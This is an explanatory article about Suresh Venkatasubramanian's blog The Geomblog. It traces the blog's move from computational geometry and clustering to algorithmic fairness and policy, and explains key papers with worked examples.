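# The Geomblog: Suresh Venkatasubramanian's blog, from computational geometry to algorithmic fairness and policy

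## What is The Geomblog, and who writes it?

The Geomblog is the blog of Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University. Its subtitle is "Ruminations on computational geometry, algorithms, theoretical computer science and life". He was writing it by about the end of March 2004, when he was a researcher at AT&T Labs, and the latest post that can be traced, "Transitions", dates from May 2021. His main subject moved from geometry to the fairness of decisions made with algorithms, and then to public policy. The subtitle still appears on the posts from 2016, though several of them cover none of the technical subjects it lists.

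The author signs himself Suresh Venkat online, and most readers of theory blogs would have known him by that name. He took his first degree at the Indian Institute of Technology in Kanpur and his doctorate at Stanford in 1999, with a thesis called "Geometric Shape Matching and Drug Design". He then worked at AT&T Labs and taught on the side at the University of Pennsylvania. In 2007 he joined the University of Utah, where he worked for most of the blog's existence. While he was there, the Max Planck Institute for Informatics introduced him as a speaker whose interests included high-dimensional geometry, algorithms for large data and clustering (dividing data into groups of similar items), and said that algorithmic fairness by then took up much of his time. In 2021 he moved to Brown and joined the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP).

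### The three fields

Computational geometry is the study of algorithms for problems about points, shapes and distances. One example is a simplified version of the problem in Venkat's thesis title. Many drugs work by fitting into a pocket on a protein, so a chemist who has one molecule that works may want to know whether another contains the same arrangement of atoms. If we treat each molecule as a set of points in space, the question is whether we can turn and slide the first set onto part of the second. There are infinitely many ways to turn and slide it, but placing three points that are not on a line determines where all the others go. So a program can take three such atoms from the first molecule and try them against every ordered choice of three atoms in the second. If the second molecule has twenty atoms, that makes 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 positions to check, which a computer can do quickly.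 With two thousand atoms there are about eight billion, so a geometer would look for a faster method. Real molecules also bend, so an approximate match has to do, which makes the problem harder.

Theoretical computer science, or theory for short, is the mathematical study of what computers can compute and how much time and memory they need to do it. Much of it consists of proofs that no program can use less than a certain amount of either. Sorting is the standard example, and van Melkebeek (2004), in *A Free Lunch Theorem For Circuit Complexity*, went over the argument while reporting on a week of research talks. Suppose you want to put four playing cards in order by comparing two at a time. The cards may lie in any of 24 orders. Each comparison has two possible outcomes, so four comparisons can tell apart at most 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 orders, and you need at least five. In general, if what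 you already know leaves *e* possible orders, you need at least log₂ *e* comparisons. For *n* unsorted cards, *e* is *n*! (that is, 1 × 2 × … × *n*), and the bound grows like *n* log *n*. If you are adding one new card to a sorted row, *e* is only the number of places it could go, and ten comparisons are enough for a thousand places.

Theorists also measure how much memory a program needs. For any program that multiplies two *n*-digit binary numbers, the time multiplied by the memory must be at least proportional to *n*². But van Melkebeek reported that Philipp Woelfel had found a randomised program that computes just one digit of the answer, with a very small chance of error. For that program, time multiplied by memory is only about *n* log² *n*. A slight change in the question can greatly change the time and memory needed, and theorists spend much of their time finding out where this happens.

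Algorithmic fairness is the study of whether decisions made with algorithms treat people and groups justly, and how to test and correct those decisions. For example, a firm's software might reject any job applicant with an employment gap of more than a year, without seeing whether the applicant is a man or a woman. If a hundred men and a hundred women apply, sixty men and thirty women might get through, because more of the women had taken time out to raise children. Everyone faced the same rule, but women passed at half the rate. American lawyers use the term disparate impact for a practice that is neutral on its face but disadvantages a protected group. The hard part is deciding whether the shared rule or the unequal pass rates should count, and a theorem about running time doesn't help with that.

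Researchers on such questions first met regularly at FAT/ML, a series of workshops on Fairness, Accountability and Transparency in Machine Learning (the branch of computing in which programs derive their rules from examples). The workshops began in 2014. An annual research conference, FAT*, followed in 2018 and is now called FAccT. In *A short course on FATML*, Venkat (2016) described a course he was teaching in Allahabad in December 2016, under an Indian government scheme that brings Indian researchers back from abroad to share what they know. He hoped to turn the lectures into a set of notes, and planned an undergraduate course on ethics and data science for the following autumn.

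### From 2004 to 2021

The first trace of The Geomblog is on another blog, *Computational Complexity*, written by Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist then at the University of Chicago. On 24 March 2004, Fortnow wrote that schools should not impose evolution on pupils as the truth but should lay out the reasoning, as he did when teaching his students the Church–Turing thesis (roughly, the claim that one simple idealised machine can compute whatever any computer can). Venkat objected in a comment that schools teach children Newton's physics without any such careful argument. Fortnow found this strange and asked an Indian graduate student how he had learned physics. The student said that his class got formulas and never did an experiment. In a post on 26 March, Fortnow contrasted this with his own school in New Jersey, where the teacher fired a metal ball at a falling stuffed monkey. He then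 added an update saying that Venkat had answered on his weblog, and that perhaps one data point was not enough to generalise about Indian education.

Fortnow's update is undated, but it implies that Venkat started his blog by about the end of March 2004. The oldest traceable posts are from that May. AT&T's laboratories were by then in trouble. In the same week as the exchange about physics, Fortnow commented on a newspaper story about their downfall and argued that the company had failed to make money from most of what its researchers invented. Venkat therefore started the blog while working at a shrinking industrial laboratory, three years before he became a full-time academic.

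The posts fall into three overlapping periods by subject. From 2004 until about 2013, Venkat wrote mainly about geometry, algorithms and the working life of theorists. "Time to cluster!" (February 2016) is a late example. From about 2014 he turned to fairness, and "Axiomatic perspective on fairness, and the power of discussion" (September 2016) is typical. Towards the end he wrote more about policy, and "Transitions", which includes news of the White House and Brown, is from this period.

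Venkat published twelve posts between 14 February and 12 December 2016, during the blog's middle period.

| Date (2016) | Post | Matter |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | A post on cartograms | Maps |
| 25 February | Time to cluster! | A contract for a book on clustering |
| 17 May | Google Recruiter Survey | Parody |
| 27 May | The Man Who Knew Infinity | Film review |
| 17 June | NIPS Reviewing | How a conference scores papers |
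| 25 July | Pokégyms at Dagstuhl | Note from a research seminar |
| 25 July | Carl Zimmer's series on exploring his genome | Recommended reading |
| 17 August | FOCS workshops and travel grants | Deadlines |
| 26 August | Congrats to John Moeller, Ph.D | A student's thesis |
| 26 September | Axiomatic perspective on fairness | A new paper |
| 20 October | Modeling thorny problems | How to pose questions about ethics |
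| 12 December | A short course on FATML | Teaching |

The last three posts of the year are all about fairness or ethics. None of the nine before them is, although Venkat mentions fairness in passing in two, the posts on Zimmer and Moeller. A dozen posts is a small sample, but the change of subject looks gradual, with the blog covering both old and new topics for some time. Moeller's thesis work had the same mixture. He started on a problem in curved spaces, moved on to machine learning, and helped with the fairness research along the way.

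The Geomblog carried twelve posts in ten months, about one every four weeks, with none in March, April or November. Readers of theory blogs had once been used to much more. Fortnow's blog carried seventeen posts in March 2004 alone, though that does not show how often Venkat posted in his early years.

### What the posts are like

Most of the 2016 posts are short, and Venkat seems to have written them as things came up. Some are plain notices, such as one in August passing on the deadlines for workshop proposals and student travel grants at FOCS, one of the main theory conferences. Others explain one research community to another. In "NIPS Reviewing" he told his readers that NIPS, a leading machine learning conference, had received more than 2,400 submissions and given him seven to review. He expected theorists to find so small a number incomprehensible, since thirty counts as a light load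 on their own committees. He was interested that the organisers had replaced the single overall score with separate marks for technical quality, novelty, impact and clarity. He had long thought it rather pointless to ask a single reviewer to accept or reject a paper, because a conference has limited room and no reviewer sees all the competing papers.

Conference reports were a common form on theory blogs. Van Melkebeek wrote his as a guest on Fortnow's blog, from Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre where computer scientists meet for week-long seminars. He picked out roughly one talk a day and mentioned the afternoon kept free for a hike in the woods. Twelve years later, Venkat reported from Dagstuhl that the whole place had become a site in the mobile game Pokémon Go. This reminded him of a 2008 post in which Fortnow lamented that wireless internet was keeping people there from spending time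 together. Venkat was glad to find the book of handwritten abstracts still in use. Theory bloggers read and answered one another for years, in comments and in their own posts.

Venkat published longer work on the blog in instalments. He and Sergei Vassilvitskii wrote a series of posts on clustering, and in February 2016 they signed a contract with Cambridge University Press for a book on the subject. Venkat imagined a reader being surprised that clustering could fill more than one lecture.

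The "life" in the subtitle covers posts as different as the recruiter parody and a film review. The parody is a mock questionnaire for Google staff who had tried to hire him, open until "Monday, May 44", with a comment box named after /dev/null, where Unix computers discard unwanted output. Ten days later he reviewed the film about the mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan. He generally avoids films about mathematicians because they stay so far from the mathematics, and he was worried about this one, but it moved him, especially its long conversations about intuition and proof.

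### Posting less, and who noticed

Venkat gave reasons for posting less often. In December 2009 he remarked that Twitter was drawing material away from the blog. In May 2016, in a note at the top of the recruiter parody, he was surprised that almost three months (82 days) had passed since his last post, and he attributed the gap to the work of keeping up two blogs and Twitter. He did not name the other blog in that note, but it was probably the one to which he sent readers that September for a fuller account of his new fairness paper. If so, some of his writing on fairness from these years is on that blog, and a count of Geomblog posts understates how much he wrote on the subject.

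His explanation is plausible for the short notes, since a link, a joke or a deadline fits easily into a tweet. It works less well for the essays, at least one of which began on Twitter. "Modeling thorny problems" started as an exchange there with Hal Daumé, a former colleague who works on language processing, about how to move forward on ethics when nobody knows the right answer. To develop the point, Venkat pasted the tweets into a post and added about a dozen paragraphs. That year he also took on a book, saw a student through a doctorate, finished a paper that he and two co-authors had been thinking about for two years, and prepared two courses. He did not offer this work as a reason for posting less, but it probably contributed.

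Outside the field, journalists have paid more attention to the research than to the blog. His Max Planck Institute for Informatics biography lists coverage of his work by the radio programme *Science Friday*, NBC News and the technology site Gizmodo. NBC and Gizmodo both ran their pieces in August 2015, on whether software can be as biased as people. There is little evidence of press interest in the blog itself. The most prominent item is a *New York Times* article by Motoko Rich, "'Fibs' Sprout on Web", from 14 April 2006. It is about a craze for short poems whose lines have 1, 1, 2, 3, 5 and 8 syllables, after the Fibonacci numbers, in which each number is the sum of the two before it. Any mention of the Geomblog there would be a by-product of the craze, and is poor evidence that the newspaper's readers had taken an interest in computational geometry.

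## What did the blog contribute to geometry and to the theory community?

Venkat began a series of posts on clustering in 2009, and seven years later he was turning it into a book. The subject suits a geometer, because most ways of grouping data start by deciding how far apart two items are. Clustering is also widely used outside theory, for example by biologists to group genes and by shops to group customers. By 2010 he and Sergei Vassilvitskii were teaching it at KDD, a leading data mining conference. In *New Developments in the Theory of Clustering*, Vassilvitskii and Venkatasubramanian (2010) wrote that theoretical and applied research on clustering had often diverged, and they offered practitioners the recent theory most likely to help them.

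### The clustering series

The book draft *Clustering*, by Vassilvitskii and Venkatasubramanian, sets out the problem in full. In their definition, a distance is zero only between an object and itself, is the same in both directions, and is never longer than a detour through a third object. You then fix the number of groups, *k*, and look for the grouping with the lowest cost. If *k* weren't fixed, you could put every object in its own group, at a cost of zero, and learn nothing.

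In one version of the problem, the goal is to choose *k* centres so that the greatest distance from any object to its nearest centre is as small as possible. Finding the best centres is NP-hard, so nobody knows an efficient method and most theorists doubt that there is one. But a very simple method comes close. It takes any object as the first centre, then repeatedly adds whichever object is farthest from its nearest centre until there are *k*.

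The proof is short. Suppose you have chosen *k* centres and the worst-placed object is still at distance *D* from the nearest one. That object and the centres make *k* + 1 objects, all at least *D* apart. Any other solution also has only *k* groups, so it must put two of these objects in the same group. By the rule about detours, at least one of the two is *D*/2 or more from that group's centre. Even the best solution therefore leaves some object at least *D*/2 from its centre, so the simple method's largest distance, *D*, is at most twice the best possible. Guaranteeing a factor better than two is NP-hard.

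Keeping every object close to a centre doesn't guarantee a sensible grouping, though, because a single stray object far from everything else will get a centre to itself. One remedy is to minimize the sum of all the distances instead of the largest one. The draft also gives a method for this version, which tries swapping one centre at a time for another object and keeps the swap only if it cuts the total by, say, 1%. The final total is at most about five times the smallest possible.

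When the objects have numerical coordinates, you can average them, as the most familiar clustering method, k-means, does. It alternates between assigning each point to its nearest centre and moving each centre to the average of its assigned points. For example, suppose we want three groups from six points on a line, at 0, 2, 10, 12, 20 and 22, and we start with centres at 0, 10 and 12. The points at 0 and 2 go to the first centre, the point at 10 goes to the second, and the points at 12, 20 and 22 go to the third. The centres then move to 1, 10 and 18. The point at 12 is now closer to 10 than to 18, so it changes groups, and the centres move to 1, 11 and 21. After that nothing changes, and the method has found the three obvious pairs.

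The algorithm always stops, because both steps can only lower the sum of squared distances from points to their centres, and there are finitely many ways to group the points. But the final grouping may not be the best one. If the starting centres are 0, 2 and 10, the last four points all join the third centre, which moves to 16 and stays there. The sum of squared distances is then 104, compared with 6 when the points are grouped into the three pairs.

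So the choice of starting centres matters a lot. Only eight of the twenty ways to choose three of the six points take one from each pair. K-means++, which Vassilvitskii and David Arthur had introduced in 2007, improves the odds. It picks the first centre at random and each later one with a probability proportional to its squared distance from the nearest centre so far. If the first centre is 0, the squared distances of the other points are 4, 100, 144, 400 and 484, which add up to 1,132. The chance that the second centre is 2, the other point in the same pair, is therefore 4 in 1,132, compared with one in five for a plain random choice. Over all possible starts, k-means++ takes one point from each pair about 95% of the time, compared with 40% for random choice.

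A stray point is still likely to get a centre if it is far enough away, but this is less certain than when you always take the farthest point. Vassilvitskii and Venkatasubramanian go through most of the proof that the expected cost of k-means++ is at most a multiple of log *k* times the best possible. Plain random starts have no guarantee.

All this assumes you know how many groups to ask for. In March 2010, Venkat discussed the elbow method, a popular way to choose that number, *k*. You plot the lowest cost for each *k* and look for the bend where adding groups stops helping much. For the six points, the costs for one to six groups are 406, 106, 6, 4, 2 and 0. Most people would say there are three groups, but the sharpest bend in the curve is at two. Schubert (2022) argued in *Stop using the elbow criterion for k-means* that teachers should stop recommending the method because it has little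 theory behind it and easily leads to poor conclusions, while better alternatives have long been known. The book draft has a chapter on elbows, followed by two on other ways to choose *k*.

The book contract came in February 2016. The draft has twenty chapters, from the basics to methods for streaming data. Its authors thought clustering was usually taught as a bag of tricks, and they wanted to explain what each method assumes about the shape of the data. They still call the draft a work in progress, and an early footnote refers the reader to "Section ??". Cambridge does not appear to have published the book, perhaps partly because Venkat was working more on fairness. Readers did get the posts and a free draft whose early chapters are good enough to learn from.

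### Distances between shapes

In 2010 Venkat also wrote a series called "The Shape of Shape Analysis Research", which examines what follows from starting the study of shapes by defining a distance between them, and whether that is a sound way to start. Defining a distance is appealing because, with a number for how different two shapes are, you can search a collection for the nearest match or cluster the collection with the methods above.

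The difficulty is that there are many such numbers. Suppose one hiker walks a straight ten-kilometre path. Another walks to the far end, returns to the start, and walks to the far end again. If you compare only the ground they covered, the distance between their tracks is zero. Geometers who care about the order of travel often use the Fréchet distance instead. Suppose a leash joins the two hikers, and each may slow down or wait but must follow their own route in order. The Fréchet distance is the length of the shortest leash that lets both finish, which here is five kilometres. A ranger worried about erosion would want the first answer, and someone studying how people get lost would want the second. Vassilvitskii and Venkatasubramanian warn that choosing a distance is also a decision in clustering, because different distances produce different groups.

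A distance also has to be practical to compute. The standard method for the Fréchet distance takes time proportional to the square of the number of points on the curves. At the 2010 Symposium on Computational Geometry (SoCG), Anne Driemel, Sariel Har-Peled and Carola Wenk presented a much faster approximation. They assumed that the length of curve inside any circle is at most a fixed multiple of the circle's radius, so the curve can't double back on itself too much. By simplifying the curves first, they made the running time nearly proportional to the number of points. Their paper was probably the favourite of the Sydney geometer who wrote *Some SoCG'10 papers* (2010). The geometer thought the assumption reasonable for many uses, though not for the tracks of football players.

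### Teaching and popular writing

Some of the blog was for nonspecialists. In 2005 Venkat reviewed *Numb3rs*, an American television drama about a mathematician who helps the FBI solve crimes, and in 2008 he wrote about classroom demonstrations. Every few years he returned to cartograms, maps that resize each region to match its population or some other quantity. In 2016 he recalled being accused of being a "liberal shill" for an earlier attempt at the subject.

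That February he reported on a dinner at a workshop on information theory in San Diego. Each of the three courses came in two versions, one from a human chef's recipe and one from a recipe by IBM's Watson software. The diners had to say which was which, and the majority got all three right. Watson's combinations were stranger, and the software did not account for texture.

In his most thoughtful post on teaching, from the same month, he wrote that most of the material for a course on algorithms or geometry was already on the web, so he had come to see himself as a guide who shows students what matters and finds a path that is neither too steep nor too flat. He found it harder to teach people how to read a research paper, which he did in a seminar called Reading With Purpose. If he only asked questions, he seemed to be playing a game in which he had no stake, but if he gave his own answers,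 his authority might push out equally valid but less well-formed approaches. He tried to get around this with a lot of discussion, admitted that it was a struggle, and asked readers for tips.

### Who owns a review?

On 4 February 2016 Venkat asked his readers whether they would work with him if they knew he planned to publish all the reviews of his papers. He had read about a musician who posts reviews of her performances on her website, with her responses. He thought doing the same would show people how peer review works and make him slower to submit half-finished work. He also expected it to be harder to get a paper accepted by "changing the introduction", which he said happened shockingly often.

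He expected his co-authors to object, but the strongest resistance came from reviewers. Some said they might refuse to review his papers, and others said the idea would discourage people from reviewing at all if it caught on. Four days later he replied with "Who owns a review, and who's having the conversation?", which attributed the disagreement to two different views of what a review is.

In the first picture of reviewing, the reviewer and the author have a conversation, helped by the editor or programme committee. Its purpose is to improve the paper, so the author may as well make it public. In the second, the reviewer advises the editor, who has limited space and must decide what to accept. The editor shows the author this advice only as a courtesy, and publishing it would be outrageous. Venkat thought that most authors held the first picture and most reviewers the second. Reviewers would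 then be writing for the editor rather than the author, which would explain why their reviews so often strike authors as harsh or arbitrary.

He then gave three reasons against his own plan. A senior researcher who publishes criticism of joint work would get less of the blame, and more of the credit, than co-authors who are students, women or members of minorities. If some co-authors agreed and others refused, people might wonder what those who refused had to hide. And reviewers would not stay anonymous, because someone would eventually write a program to match them by their style.

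Three other objections did not persuade him. He answered the claim that reviewers would be scared away by saying that plenty of younger researchers were desperate for the chance to review. He called the copyright argument a cop-out, because a conference could settle the matter when it set up its committee. He saw no ethical problem either, since nobody had promised reviewers that authors would keep the reviews secret. The US National Science Foundation already sent applicants the reviews of their grant proposals and did not forbid posting them.

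His answer about frightened reviewers is the weakest, because it conflicts with his own point about anonymity. If a program can work out who wrote a review, a junior researcher who criticises a powerful one has good reason to worry, and that has little to do with "fragile egos". His first two reasons are better, but they apply only when authors publish reviews on their own initiative. If a conference publishes the reviews of every paper, readers can't infer anything from an author's choice. Venkat mentioned that several conferences he worked with were experimenting with this. He decided not to post his reviews, but thought it a pity because reviewers would remain less accountable than he wanted.

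Geometers had a similar argument about who should control their conference papers. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main American society for computer scientists, published the proceedings of SoCG, and the blog discussed whether the conference should leave ACM for LIPIcs, Schloss Dagstuhl's open-access series. The proceedings have appeared in LIPIcs since 2015, though it is hard to say how much the blog had to do with the move.

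### Among the theory blogs

In March 2009 Venkat complained that people did not count geometry blogs as part of the theory blogosphere. By the time SoCG met at Snowbird, Utah, in June 2010, there were enough of them to be hard to overlook. *Some SoCG'10 papers* pointed readers to three reports by Sorelle Friedler, later Venkat's co-author on fairness, and others by David Eppstein, Har-Peled and Venkat. The bloggers discussed the results as well as listing them. Friedler and Har-Peled had both already written about Timothy Chan's new way of dividing a set of points so that a program can search it quickly, which improved on a 1992 method and was simpler.

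Venkat also traded posts with theorists outside geometry, such as Michael Mitzenmacher of Harvard and Lance Fortnow, and published guest posts. On 1 February 2016 he published a reply by Piotr Indyk, an occasional guest, to an editorial by Moshe Vardi in the ACM's magazine. Vardi had written of a "moral hazard" in the unproved assumptions on which much of complexity theory rests, and one of his examples was a paper by Indyk and Arturs Backurs on edit distance, the number of single-letter changes needed to turn one string into another ("cluster" is one change away from "bluster"). The textbook method takes time proportional to the square of the length, so two strings of a million letters need about a trillion steps. Indyk and Backurs had proved that no method can be substantially faster unless SETH is false. SETH is, roughly, the assumption that no method for solving certain logic puzzles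 is much faster than trying every possible answer.

The *Boston Globe* had reported this under the headline that computer scientists had spent forty years looking for a solution that doesn't exist. The headline left out the condition about SETH. Indyk replied that Vardi was confusing what journalists wrote with what scientists did, and should say which he objected to. Vardi answered on the magazine's site, and Indyk replied again.

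## Why did the blog turn to algorithmic fairness, and what did it argue?

The blog turned to algorithmic fairness because Venkat's research had. In December 2014 he wrote a post linking a NIPS workshop on fairness, the first in the FAT/ML series, to his work with Sorelle Friedler of Haverford College and Carlos Scheidegger of the University of Arizona. That same month, the three of them and two colleagues released a method for testing data for disparate impact. He gave his own account of the change in his research in a November 2018 post called "What do I work on?"

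Data mining had already brought Venkat close to such questions. The same clustering error that makes a shop send a customer a useless coupon could make a bank refuse someone a mortgage. In July 2016 he recommended Carl Zimmer's articles about exploring his own genome, and noted that a series of seemingly arbitrary choices in the computation leads to conclusions about a person's health. Zimmer had compared the analysis to an early telescope, good enough to discover planets but not to spot every asteroid heading for Earth. Venkat thought there was a lesson in this for anyone doing data mining.

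### Guessing who is who

The American law on disparate impact goes back to 1971, when the Supreme Court ruled against the Duke Power Company for requiring a high school diploma that had little to do with the work and kept many Black employees from promotion. According to *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022), the most common test is the four-fifths rule in the federal guidelines for employers. Under this rule, a practice has a disparate impact if one group's selection rate is below 80% of the highest group's rate.

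*Certifying and removing disparate impact* (Feldman, Friedler and colleagues, 2014) connected this rule to a guessing game. The firm whose software passed 60 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women fails the rule because the ratio of the two rates is 0.5. Someone who sees only who passed, and has to guess each applicant's sex, does best by guessing that those who passed are men and the rest are women. These guesses are wrong for 30% of the women and 40% of the men. The average of these two figures, the balanced error rate, is 0.35. Tossing a coin would give 0.5, so the outcomes reveal something about sex.

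If the women's pass rate is still 30% and the firm is exactly on the four-fifths line, 37.5% of the men pass. Your guesses are then wrong about 30% of the women and 62.5% of the men, so the balanced error rate is 0.4625. An error below that indicates a problem, because a lower ratio means that more men pass, which makes the guessing easier. In general, the threshold is ½ − *β*/8, where *β* is the share of the disadvantaged group that passes.

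An inspector can use this without seeing the firm's software. The inspector removes the column for sex from the applicant data and trains a program to guess each applicant's sex from the rest. Any selection rule that fails the four-fifths test is a way of guessing sex. So if the best possible guesser has an error above 0.4625, no rule that selects at least 30% of the women can fail the test, and the firm can keep its software secret. If the guesser does better than that, the inspector has learned only that a discriminatory rule is possible. For instance, gaps in employment may reveal which applicants are women, but the firm may not be using them.

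The test gets weaker as selection gets tougher. If 1% of women and 2% of men get a job, the ratio is still 0.5, but the balanced error rate is 0.495, which is hard to distinguish from random guessing. Feldman and colleagues saw that a company might exploit this by interviewing many people from the protected group it didn't intend to hire, since that lowers the group's selection rate. They also tried the method on three real data sets, and none of the data it certified showed disparate impact with any of the three learning algorithms they used.

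They then offered a way to repair data that fail. In their invented example, women average 550 on a test and men 400, and the women's scores are twice as spread out. A woman with 750 and a man with 500 rank equally high among their own sex, so the repair gives both of them 625. Everyone keeps their rank within their own group, and the score no longer reveals a person's sex. The repair chooses the new scores using a geometric measure called the earthmover distance. If each group's scores are a heap of earth, this distance is the least work needed to shovel one heap into the shape of the other. The repair picks the shape with the smallest total distance from the original heaps. An employer worried about losing useful information can move the scores only part of the way. Texas similarly ranks students within their own school when it admits the top tenth of every high school to its state university.

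But the repair moves the man with 500 up to 625 and a woman with 500 down to 437.5. Whether this removes a bias or introduces one depends on why the averages differed, which the method in the 2014 paper can't determine.

Lawyers later raised other objections. One of the three data sets came from New Haven, where the city threw out a promotion exam for firefighters because too few minority candidates had done well. The Supreme Court ruled in 2009 that throwing it out was itself racial discrimination. *Fairness and Explainability in Automatic Decision-Making Systems* (2022) argues that computer scientists model an idealised version of disparate impact doctrine that ignores how the courts have narrowed it. For example, a plaintiff must identify the specific practice that caused the harm, and a test on a whole data set doesn't do that. Feldman and colleagues had conceded part of this, noting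 that the Supreme Court had resisted a rigid formula and that an employer can defend a disparity by showing a business need for it.

### Why publishing the code isn't enough

In October 2015 Venkat wrote "An algorithm isn't 'just code'", a short post pointing to a longer essay on why a learned model is unlike a recipe that you can read and correct. If a soup is too salty, a cook can find the line about salt and change it. But suppose a program has data on ten thousand soups and diners' ratings of them, and it adjusts a hundred quantities a little at a time until the predicted rating stops rising. No line in the program mentions salt, and the hundred final numbers work together, so if you lower one, the others may no longer suit it.

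Venkatasubramanian made a similar argument under his full name in April 2016, on a blog at the London School of Economics. He called learning algorithms "meta-algorithms" because they produce another algorithm, and that second algorithm decides who gets a loan. Even the people who build learning algorithms can't be sure what they will produce. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2015) had likewise written in *We Built Them, But We Don't Understand Them* that programmers understand each step a machine takes but not the result of billions of steps.

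If reading the code isn't enough, you have to test what the program does. The guessing game is one such test. In newer work, he and his colleagues removed the information provided by a single feature, such as an applicant's postcode, and checked whether the decisions changed. He was optimistic because any advance that helps a program find hidden patterns also helps an inspector look for them. But his optimism is justified only if the inspector's program is as good as the firm's, since a weaker one may certify data from which the firm's program can still infer who is a woman.

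The recipe comparison can also understate people's responsibility. Somebody chose the soups and decided to maximize diners' ratings, and those choices are as easy to read and correct as a line about salt. Cosma Shalizi, a statistician at Carnegie Mellon, has doubts about the field's name for a related reason. In *Ethical and Political Issues in Data Mining*, he writes that his title describes what worries people better than "algorithmic fairness" does, partly because he doesn't think algorithms are at the core of much of it.

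### Three spaces and two beliefs

The September 2016 post mostly describes how hard the next paper was to write. Venkat called it a longer slog than any of his other attempts to connect computer science with another subject. People used "fairness" and "bias" to mean completely different things, so he and his co-authors kept trying out their framework on existing papers and in conversation, and revising it. He still had no idea whether the result was any good. One of the paper's central terms came from outside computer science, after Nicholas Diakopoulos and Solon Barocas, a founder of FAT/ML, pointed them to the literature on "constructs".

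In *On the (im)possibility of fairness* (2016), Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian start from the idea that similar people should get similar treatment, and ask what kind of similarity matters. Suppose a college wants students who persevere. Perseverance belongs to the construct space, the traits the college would like to base its decision on. Nobody can see it directly, so the college hands out a questionnaire, and the answers belong to the observed space. The offers and rejections make up the decision space. A fair procedure would give similar decisions to people who are close together in the construct space, but the college has only the observed space to work from, so it has to assume something about how the two are related.

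One possible assumption is "what you see is what you get", meaning that the data reflect the traits closely enough. The other is "we're all equal", meaning that the groups have much the same spread of traits, so any large difference between them in the data must come from something other than the traits.

Suppose one group of applicants averages 600 on an entrance test and another averages 500. A college that trusts the test will treat two applicants with 550 alike, regardless of group. It would see taking the same share of each group as turning away better applicants for worse ones. A college that believes the groups are equal will attribute the 100-point gap to a fault in the test or in what came before it. To that college, an applicant from the second group with 550 is equal to one from the first with 650, and treating all the 550s alike is discrimination. Each college would think the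 other's policy wrong, and the scores can't settle which is right, because the gap would look the same either way.

The test may also exaggerate a real gap. If the real gap is 40 points and the test adds another 60, trusting the scores leaves the second group too far behind, and taking equal shares overcorrects. Friedler and colleagues discuss a case like this and find that neither approach works.

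Which belief is reasonable also depends on what the college is for. A college that wants students who are ready now may think the test measures this well, while one looking for the potential people had at birth may trust the same test much less. Some people accept that the groups differ today but think a college should ignore the difference because it comes from things outside applicants' control, such as bad schools. Friedler and colleagues count this as a version of "we're all equal" because the mathematics is the same.

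They use geometry to measure how much each step distorts the one before. If two applicants are 10 points apart in ability and 12 points apart in score, the distance has changed by 2. The distortion is the largest such change for any pair. Theorists already used this measure to check how much they distorted complicated data by reducing it to fewer dimensions. If the scores distort ability by at most 2 points, and the college's ranking distorts the scores by at most 3, then the ranking distorts ability by at most 5. That is essentially the proof that a college can be fair if scores closely reflect ability.

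Even then, if the college can only say yes or no and the cut-off is 550, applicants with scores of 549 and 550 get opposite answers. Friedler and colleagues show that yes-or-no decisions rule out strict fairness for this reason. An earlier framework by Cynthia Dwork and colleagues compares people's chances of each outcome instead, so these two applicants could have a 49% and a 50% chance of a place.

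Friedler and colleagues again use the earthmover distance, along with a relative of it from research on matching shapes, to compare whole groups. You can't directly compare a set of abilities with a set of test scores, but you can compare how people are spaced in each. They define structural bias as a measurement shifting the groups relative to one another much more than it distorts the spacing within each group. Venkat had blogged about distances between shapes in 2010, and here the two shapes are a population's abilities and its scores.

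You can't use this to calculate the bias in a real test, because one of the two shapes can't be observed. Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian knew that, and considered the definitions a bigger contribution than the theorems. Their journal version, *The (Im)possibility of fairness* (2021), went from three spaces to four by dividing decisions, too, into the ideal and the observed. The University of Washington lecture *On the (Im)possibility of Fairness* (2020), based on the 2016 paper, covers how people's traits become data, a step that most designers of algorithms ignore or leave to other experts.

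### Progress without a single scale

Three weeks after the post about the paper, Venkat's "Modeling thorny problems" described progress on ethical questions as a partial order, an ordering in which some pairs can't be ranked. Suppose program A wrongly rejects 20 of every 100 good applicants, and women pass at 0.6 times the men's rate. Program B wrongly rejects 15, with a ratio of 0.7, so it is better than A on both measures. Program C wrongly rejects 10, but its ratio is 0.5. C is neither better nor worse than B until someone decides how much each measure matters.

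Venkatasubramanian wrote that computer scientists are good at getting from A to B. When they reach the best program of one kind and compare it with the best of another, they are arguing about beliefs. He therefore thought that choosing how to pose a question matters more for progress than the details of any solution. But he also advised a student to "Model narrowly; solve broadly", because her model was so general that he feared it missed the essence of the problem.

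He had sent readers to his other blog for an explanation of the paper. That blog was probably *Algorithmic Fairness*, which he wrote with Friedler and other colleagues. Haverford College's page for newcomers, *What is algorithmic fairness and why is it important?*, collected articles and directed readers to the FAT/ML site for more. Venkatasubramanian wrote that preparing his Allahabad course that December had forced him to organise his thoughts, and that he was already seeing how the literature fitted together.

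### What the critics said

By 2018 there were so many definitions of fairness that the definitions themselves were drawing criticism. The 2018 ICML tutorial *Defining and Designing Fair Algorithms* argued that nearly all the prominent ones could do serious harm if a designer used them as goals. In *The Myth in the Methodology*, Green and Hu (2018) went further and doubted that any formula could certify a decision as fair. They pointed out that everyone can agree that similar people should get similar treatment and still disagree about what makes two people similar.

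Venkatasubramanian and his co-authors had already granted that. They had said that nobody can observe the distance between two people in the construct space, and he had written that he wasn't looking for a single definition of fairness. Green and Hu also disliked talk of the "impossibility of fairness", which they feared would make people give up. They were referring to other results, by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues and by Alexandra Chouldechova, about statistics that can't all balance at once. The title of the 2016 paper invites the same complaint, but Venkatasubramanian and his co-authors concluded that people should state their beliefs and then choose a remedy, not give up.

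A harder objection is that comparing groups can distract from whether a program is any good. Green and Hu's example is COMPAS, which predicts whether defendants will reoffend. Researchers argued at length over whether its errors fell more heavily on Black defendants, and paid less attention to how often it was wrong overall. The 2014 test doesn't measure how good a program's decisions are either. A firm that hired by tossing a coin would pass it easily, since nobody could guess an applicant's sex from the result.

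Some firms do something close to this, according to Narayanan (2025) in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*. He describes a program that rates job applicants on video. It gave the same video much higher scores after testers digitally added a bookshelf or glasses. Companies selling such software advertise that it has passed audits for bias, but he knows of none that has let outsiders check whether it can pick good employees.

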